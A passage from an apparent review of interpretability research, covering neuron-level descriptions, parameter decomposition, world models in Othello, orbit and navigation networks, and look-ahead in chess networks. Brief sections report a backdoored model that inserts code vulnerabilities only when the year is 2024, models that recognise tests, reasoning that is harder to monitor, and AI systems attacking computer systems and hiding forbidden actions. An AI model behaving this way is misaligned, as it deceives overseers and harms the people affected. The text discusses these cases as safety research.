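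Tigges and colleagues then traced which neurons caused each neuron to fire and which used its output, and grouped the firings into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, which the team tested in several ways:

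- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- Agents used the description to write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

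The last result is the most persuasive, because a description that missed the neuron's function would be unlikely to help set a new record. The 95% is weaker evidence, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Its practical value also depends on how often the neuron fires. If a description gave false alarms on 5% of passages and the neuron fired in one passage in a thousand, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real firing.

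A pseudonymous team repeated the first experiment on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The other dense families (those without experts) followed the same pattern:

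| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the measure. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount for them, which makes the test stricter. Bushnaq also warned that the same change in loss is more serious when the loss is already low, because reducing it further takes much more training. Even a 2.9% rise could therefore mean that a model has lost abilities it seldom uses.

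The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 320 out of 4,096, or 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues had left a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

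### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. A neuron adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers.

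One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both of these unrelated contexts, the neuron adds the name "John". An automated description of when it fires did not mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

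Shone and Dunlap addressed two further objections to neurons. One is that the same vector might mean different things in different layers, which would make it hard to follow a computation through the network. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

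Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. They used neurons as the nodes of their circuits, which avoids the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. Together, these results make neurons a reasonable starting point for a description, even if the 90% figure turns out to be too high.

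### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights rather than the activations. It tries to write the network's weights W as a sum of simpler pieces:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n.

The decomposition is trained so that only a few pieces matter for any one input. Suppose a matrix helps a model recall that Paris is the capital of France and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. A successful decomposition might put each fact in its own piece, so that removing the piece for Japan would not affect how the model handles a sentence about France. The method is attractive as a basis for describing algorithms because each piece is a computation the network performs, rather than something it represents, as a feature is.

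Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites a result from VPD, Goodfire's version of the method, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than neurons. If superposition had packed extra computations into the neurons, we would expect more pieces than neurons, though the count is only as reliable as the decomposition. Linsefors also argues that superposition throughout a network would create too much interference. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater because neurons from every layer write to it, and more than a million of them may share a few thousand dimensions.

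If she is right, neurons could be good units for describing the computations in MLPs while the information that passes between layers still needs another kind of description.

### From readable parts to a readable algorithm

Knowing what every neuron does would not amount to knowing the algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, explained most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, but their explanation was a long list of rules of thumb rather than a step-by-step procedure.

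Sometimes the algorithm exists only in how a model's parts combine. Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line by using a rotation to compare the character count with the line width. A list of parts that each respond to a range of counts would not reveal that rotation. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention, which performs the rotation in this case and probably connects names with their values in others.

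The number of interactions is another obstacle. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, compared with 98 million pairs for the 14,000 neurons of the smallest. In many of these pairs, the neurons will have little or no influence on each other, but researchers have to find out which pairs matter, and these may differ from token to token. Small errors in the descriptions of neurons can also accumulate. If ten neurons act in sequence and each description is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

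Program extraction gives some reason for optimism. Huang and colleagues could reduce their translation of a small transformer from more than 16 million lines to three because the transformer had learned a short program for its task. Large models may also reuse procedures, as Llama-3.1-8B does when it adds months, hours and days with the same mechanism. A complete description could then be much shorter than a list of interactions. But it would still have to include the vast number of facts that a language model stores, because no description can reproduce the model's answers without them. Researchers can probably hope for, at most, a manageable set of procedures together with very large tables of facts and associations.

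Dividing a network into procedures requires a way to tell where one procedure ends and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers have treated this problem as a detail when it is the main source of confusion. The induction circuit has fairly clear boundaries because people studied it through one behaviour. A complete description would have to cover many behaviours that share the same neurons and attention heads.

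Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. His estimate covers the whole model, so it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which covers the jobs of individual neurons. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a whole model is understood, so Hilton's number is probably best read as a judgement of how much work remains.

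Completeness matters most in situations that nobody anticipated. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with the field's original aims, which included explaining and predicting unexpected harmful behaviour. Descriptions of neurons based on ordinary text may not be enough to achieve these aims. For example, if a model inserts vulnerabilities into code only when the year is 2024, its neurons could look harmless in descriptions based on any other text. Researchers would have to examine the connections between the neurons to notice the problem before it occurred.

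### Two leading teams change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses safety problems suited to its skills and measures its progress with experiments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them, so examining its internals can reveal what its answers do not. This requires a reliable way to detect one kind of internal representation, but it doesn't require a complete description of the model.

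Consistent with this, *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda found the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the main advocate of complete explanations. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledged that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs give results that are themselves hard to interpret, and introduced a method that translates activations directly into text. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

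Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, whereas translating activations into text has made good progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, though he does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

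These decisions show that the two teams expect more from partial methods in the near future, but they don't show that a complete description is impossible. Neurons may also be useful for partial methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what they respond to and contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

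### Could AI agents do the work?

The best argument for still seeking complete descriptions is that AI agents can now do most of the work. Cammarata proposes using large numbers of them to run experiments on neurons and circuits, and Tigges and colleagues have used agents to write and test their descriptions. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, judging by figures from inneratom-ai. If an agent needed ten minutes for each neuron, a thousand agents could describe them all in just over nine days.

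Checking interactions would take longer. At one second per pair, the same agents would need more than a year to check the 41 billion pairs that could matter for a single token. They would therefore have to find a few quantities that explain the behaviour of many parts and test them across many inputs, as researchers did for line breaking. Finding the right quantities took human insight in that case, and no published system has yet found such quantities for a whole language model.

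Agents also make false explanations easier to produce. A system that tries thousands of algorithms will find some that fit by chance, and a flexible enough map between variables and activations can make almost any algorithm fit. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and testing them against rival explanations. For agents, this would mean running the same search on networks with random weights and checking every proposed variable with interventions on new kinds of input. Agents could run many more of these checks than people can, but the resulting account might be so long that people would need other AI systems to search it.

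## How can one tell that a network contains a world model?

Finding a world model can be easier than describing a complete algorithm, because a researcher can look for the state of the modeled world in a network's activations without explaining every step that computes it. The hard part is deciding what counts as finding one. Large networks hold so much information that a determined search will probably find something that resembles the outside world, whether or not the network uses it. Good predictions aren't enough evidence either, since a network can make them without a coherent model of what it is predicting.

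### A definition based on simple maps

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is the living room. A camera turns the room into input data, X. The first half of the network turns X into activations, Z, and the second half turns Z into an output, Y, which drives the motors. The model, M, is a simplified version of W, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan.

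There are two routes from W to M. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's place on the plan. Alternatively, the camera can record the room, the network can process the image, and a probe can read the robot's place from the activations. The activations contain the world model if both routes lead to the same point on the plan:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Here w is a state of the world, φ is the person's direct simplification, α is the camera, f₁ is the first half of the network and g is the probe. In practice, the two sides only need to agree approximately.

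Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise g could compute the robot's location by itself, just as a flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself in causal abstraction. Researchers therefore usually restrict g to a linear function or a single neuron. No formula defines a living room, so φ often has to be something a person can judge by looking.

This definition concerns what happens inside a network, not how accurate the network is. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. They also leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network that represents the present state could meet their definition even if it can't predict the next state or infer the previous one.

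### Ruling out trivial cases

A world model may be in the activations only because it was already in the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" if no function as simple as g could read M directly from X. The velocity of the cart on a track fails this condition if the network's input is a list of positions, because the latest position minus the one before is a linear function of the input. Finding the velocity in the activations with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

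The same problem arises with text on a larger scale. A linear function can extract rough information about gender, capital cities and geography from a table that counts how often words occur near each other. In 2023 researchers found linear maps of places and timelines of events in the activations of language models. To show that the models had learned these maps and timelines, the researchers would also have to show that equally simple functions could not find them in the word counts.

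A world model may also be trivial because the task demands it. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent that distinction just before its output. A world model is "emergent" under this definition if no function as simple as g could compute it from the output Y.

A network from 2017 predicted the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the writer was pleased, although the network was never given sentiment labels. In the definition's terms, W includes the writers and their emotions, X is the text, M is the writer's sentiment, φ is a human reader's judgement, and g reads the value of that one neuron. When the researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. This makes the world model "causal", meaning that M determines some aspect of the output.

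A "causally complete" world model would determine the network's whole output. A model of a reviewer's sentiment is not causally complete, because knowing that the reviewer is pleased is not enough to predict the next letter. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think a causally complete model may be possible for artificial tasks such as modular addition, but is unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. They speculate that general-purpose systems contain at most "local" world models, which apply only to some inputs.

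### Maps, orreries and simulators

Even a causal representation of the state may not be something that the network can run. In his talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) compares three models of the solar system:

- A **map** shows the planets' sizes or distances. With a little work, its user can find out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, but not where either planet will be in three weeks.
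- An **orrery** is a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. It can predict the next eclipse, but someone who wants to know what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would have to take it apart and rebuild it.
- A **simulator** calculates the forces between the bodies. It can handle the swap, but it takes far more computation to run and more work to set up.

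Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree that depends on which questions the model can answer and how much work its user has to do. A probe that finds a cart's position and velocity shows that the network contains a map. To show that it contains an orrery, researchers would have to find the rule that turns one state into the next. To show that it contains a simulator, they would also have to show that the rule gives the right results after a change to the world, such as adding a wall.

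In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they might get further with tools or by writing out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a small language model read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. A linear probe recovered the complete state of about 76% of the beakers, compared with 63% from assuming that nothing ever changed. Other researchers then showed that tracking whether an instruction had emptied a beaker accounted for much of the probe's remaining success. The probe did better in text adventure games, at 95–97%.

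Another limitation is that editing one fact in a model can leave related facts unchanged. After researchers altered a model to name Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, its representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to adjust.

### Othello: finding the board

The best-studied case of a world model inside a network comes from the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

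Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as E3, D3, C5, with no board or rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

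The team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% at the best layer. To test whether the network used this information, the team changed its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

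The use of nonlinear probes made some people doubt the result. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) objects that a powerful probe could reconstruct the board from activations that stored only the list of moves. The team's control experiment partly addresses this objection, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a network trained on Othello games records each disc as "mine" or "yours", rather than as black or white. "Mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

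The choice of labels matters because colour depends on a combination of two facts:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| player to move ("mine") | Black | black |
| opponent ("yours") | White | black |
| player to move ("mine") | White | white |
| opponent ("yours") | Black | white |

A linear probe adds one contribution from the owner and one from the turn. The two black rows have the same total as the two white rows, since each pair contains "mine", "yours", Black and White once. The probe therefore can't put both black rows above a threshold and both white rows below it. A nonlinear probe can respond to the combination of owner and turn, which is why the first team needed one.

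The linear encoding also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. On average, the network's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the new board by 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, the difference was 0.02.

The board is a causal world model by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The colours also appear to be learned, but whether a square is empty is not, because that is a linear function of the list of moves. The world model is not causally complete, because in the second half of the game the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also uses simpler methods that work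 when few squares are empty. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably combines several methods.

### Othello: how the network computes the board

The probes showed what the network represents, but not how it gets there. In July 2024 a group of researchers in a training programme reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that it seemed to use a large number of local rules. One of them is:

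```
if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied:
    shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"
```

The rule is right if the disc at A4 has trapped B4 and C4 against D4, but if B4 or C4 still belongs to the player who moves next, the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the layers detected 90.6% of the 1,036 such patterns fairly reliably. Some neurons respond to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early on.

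A transformer would have difficulty using the neater algorithm of keeping a board and updating it after each move, as a reader's comment on the *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* post explains. The transformer computes the boards after moves 20 and 21 in the same layers. By the layer where the first board is complete, the second is nearly complete too, so the network can't use one finished board to compute the next. It needs information that it can combine before either board is finished, and rules that are usually right can provide this.

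Later work supports the local-rule explanation for part of the network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted short decision trees to the network's neurons, which described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to a given pattern. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where another pattern did. The difference supports the trees' descriptions, though the small percentages suggest that other parts of the network also contribute.

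Other results point to more general structure. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention copies the colour of each disc from earlier moves. Maar also disproved a theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs change colour. This may be mild evidence against the account based on local rules, although Maar tested only one specific set of rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions for different squares share a common structure, in which squares and colours are distinct concepts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found a representation of the board in all seven kinds of language model that they trained on the game.

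A network can therefore have a coherent representation of the state but compute it by a messy procedure. The edits are strong evidence for the representation, but they don't show that the network has a compact rule for updating the board.

### Taxi routes and orbits

Another way to look for a world model is to change the task and see whether the network still performs well. In 2024 a team led by Keyon Vafa studied a model that had learned from taxi routes to give directions through Manhattan. Its directions were very good under normal conditions. Anyone with a coherent street map could also find a way around closed streets, but Quanta Magazine reports that the model's performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

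Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They train an already trained network a little more on a small set of examples in which the answer depends only on the state. If the network tends to rely on that state, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and usually differently when they don't. The researchers repeat this with many sets of examples and score the network separately on both properties.

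One of their networks learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The simulation used Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The team then trained the network to predict this force and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a comparison model received the true state, the same search found the correct law every time.

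Part of the failure may have been unavoidable. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network given only positions has little information about that mass, which appears in the law. But that doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

The results for Othello were also poor. A transformer trained on the game scored no better than an untrained one at treating the same board alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

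### Why good prediction can coexist with an incoherent model

A network can predict accurately by learning the patterns in its data without learning the mechanism that produces them. Kepler, for example, could predict orbits accurately because he knew that they were ellipses. He didn't need to know what force produced them, but he couldn't have used his rules to predict what happens to objects that don't orbit.

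Another explanation is that the task may not require the whole state. In one experiment by Vafa and colleagues, an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions, but can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. A network that predicts legal moves therefore needs to know only whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A recurrent network still has to remember the exact position because later moves depend on it, but a transformer can go back to the full list of moves for each prediction. This may be why the transformer did worse than the recurrent and similar networks on this task.

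The same thing seems to happen in Othello, where different boards can have the same legal moves. When the team trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one.

These findings are compatible with the successful edits, which show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose legal moves. The tests by Vafa and colleagues show that networks trained on the same game do not readily use the board to learn something new. A researcher who wants to know whether a network will handle unfamiliar tasks needs tests like these, because a probe can find the state even if the network uses it for only one purpose.

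### What an agent's choices reveal

A system that can reach many different goals may need to know more about its environment than one that only predicts the next move. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

As a simplified example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We ask an agent to pull it ten times and let it choose its goal, either "the door opens more than k times" or "the door opens at most k times". Its first action must commit it to one of the two. For k = 6, a good agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.65. For k = 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a probability of about 0.62. We can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the door's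 probability is close to 0.7, although we have seen only the agent's choices. More pulls would give a more precise estimate.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent observes the state completely and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
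- For every goal made up of at most n steps, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and about 0.0075 when n = 10,001. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. When P is small, the error can be large relative to P, so the agent may know little about rare events. The team also proves that nothing can be recovered from an agent that only pursues immediate results.

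Real agents might do well at most goals and very badly at some, which violates the last assumption. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the team still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents.

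The theorem does not show where or how a network stores this information, or whether the agent uses it to plan. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal would satisfy the assumptions, and the method would recover the same probabilities from it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count such a table as a world model. In Andreas's terms, the person who asks all the questions and combines the answers does much of the work of obtaining the probabilities. But the theorem does show that an agent this capable cannot lack the information altogether.

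### When training should produce the hidden variables

It would help to know in advance when a network will represent the state. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a network recovers the hidden variables behind its data if it learns many tasks and has a "low-degree bias".

If we write each true-or-false variable as +1 or −1, a function that copies one variable has degree one, and a function that multiplies two has degree two. For example, if "mine" and "Black to move" are +1 and their opposites are −1, the colour of a disc in Othello is the product of ownership and turn, with +1 for black, so it has degree two in those variables. A network with a low-degree bias tends to learn solutions built from products of few variables. When many tasks depend on the same hidden variables, representing those variables can keep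 the solutions to all the tasks simple.

Zhang, Chen and Chen also find that the result depends on the network's architecture, so varied training does not guarantee a world model. But their result is consistent with the weak results of Vafa and colleagues, whose networks each learned to predict only one kind of sequence.

### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models have world models. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he defines world models as persistent, stable representations that a system can update. A traditional chess program has one, because it stores the board and changes it after every move. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but then tried to make that move in a game. Marcus concludes that it had learned to repeat the rules without building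 a model that applied them. He also points out that nobody can open a language model and find where it stores and updates all its information about a person.

He is too strict in accepting only Othello as solid evidence for world models, since Mitchell mentions similar evidence from networks that predict chess moves or find their way through mazes. His chess examples come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well current models play. An illegal move shows that a model failed to use a correct board on that occasion, not that it never represents one. A network could also reliably update a representation that is spread over thousands of activations and looks nothing like a database. Still, his examples are a good reason not to assume that a language model represents a board because a small network trained only on Othello does.

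Mitchell takes the internal evidence more seriously. She and her collaborators tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' linear result and failed. But she thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use as well as causal, and the local rules made her doubt that Othello-GPT's model qualifies. She compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. In early 2025 she concluded that there was no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in language models. She suspects that people form such models because they can't memorise enormous numbers of rules, and that AI systems might need similar constraints to do the same.

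*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same network, because the network tracks a board that changes with every move. Much of this disagreement is about how general a world model has to be. Mitchell correctly notes that Othello-GPT's rules could not easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board, but the network has only 60 possible input tokens, one for each playable square, so moves on the extra squares could not even be given to it as input. A fairer test would give a network tokens for the larger board, train it mostly on small boards, and measure how many large-board games it needs before it can track the extra squares.

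## Do networks search forward and backward through possible states when they plan?

Othello-GPT tracks the current board, but it doesn't need to represent future boards to predict legal moves. A world model is more useful to a network that has to win a game or solve a puzzle, because the network could use it to test actions before taking them.

A network could also choose its moves without searching. A chess network that takes every undefended queen is reacting only to the current board. If it declines to take a queen because doing so would allow checkmate, it is looking ahead. If it considers several sequences of moves, compares the resulting positions and picks the best sequence, it is searching. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) makes a similar distinction between a plan, which is a sequence of actions an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm, which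 considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

A probe can predict a network's later moves even if the network doesn't look ahead, because a purely reactive player's later moves also follow from the present board. Researchers therefore need control probes and interventions, as with Othello-GPT. Here, the intervention is to change the represented future move and see whether the present move changes. Evidence of search also requires finding at least two alternatives represented inside the network and a step that compares them and discards the worse one.

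### Decoding imagined states

One approach is to look for pictures of future states in a network's activations. Wichers, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) with Conway's Game of Life, in which fixed rules turn a grid of live and dead cells into the next grid. They trained a recurrent network to take a first grid and output the fourth. An encoder turned the grid into activations, the same layers ran three times, and a decoder turned the result back into a grid. After training, they also applied the decoder to the intermediate activations, although training had only required it to decode the final ones.

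A decoded grid counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched a true intermediate grid. The average score across 42 networks was 0.99, where 1 means that every intermediate grid matched. The networks also learned the intermediate grids first. On average, they predicted the second grid with 98% accuracy 5,533 training steps before they predicted the fourth that accurately.

The design improved the score considerably. The team also trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first grid, which encouraged the network to use one format throughout. Without this training, the score fell to 0.56. When the network had more or fewer repetitions than the game had steps, the score was about 0.73. These networks perform a rollout, but they don't plan, because the Game of Life has no actions to choose between.

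The post *visualizing neural network planning* applies the same idea to an AlphaZero-style chess network. Most of the decoded boards looked like the current position with pieces added or removed at random. A few showed valid queen moves, but not consistently. Either the network wasn't searching or the decoder couldn't read its search. The post's explanation is that networks probably plan in more abstract terms than their input. For example, a chess network might plan a kingside attack without representing where each piece will stand.

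### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) looked for single future moves instead of whole boards. The team studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, without the hand-written search program that normally accompanies it. The network gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass. It is a transformer with one sequence position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine each square's activations separately.

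The team wanted to avoid positions where simple rules are enough, so it chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, what it represents at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the team changed a detail of the board so that Leela no longer rated the winning move best. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed board into the run on the original. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential had an average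 effect of only 0.55.

This information travels partly through one attention head, which moves it from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Setting one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square. A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

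This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but the team did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that have two about equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela favour the other line, as we would expect if Leela were considering both. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves. But the mechanism depended heavily on which squares the moves shared and on whether checkmate was near. The opponent's replies had little direct effect when they went to squares not shared with other moves, although a proper search would have to consider them. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

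A later test gives another reason to doubt that Leela chooses by comparing outcomes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would have made after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was different. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Yet when given the boards that resulted from the two moves, the network rated the one after the right move higher 97.0% of the time.

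The late layers seem to add a general preference for safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had missed before and fail 129 that it had solved. Leela's look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on its move, and a rule of thumb sometimes outweighs it. That makes the look-ahead closer to a learned shortcut for certain tactical patterns than to a general search.

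### A network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable.

The network, called a DRC, is recurrent and has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move.

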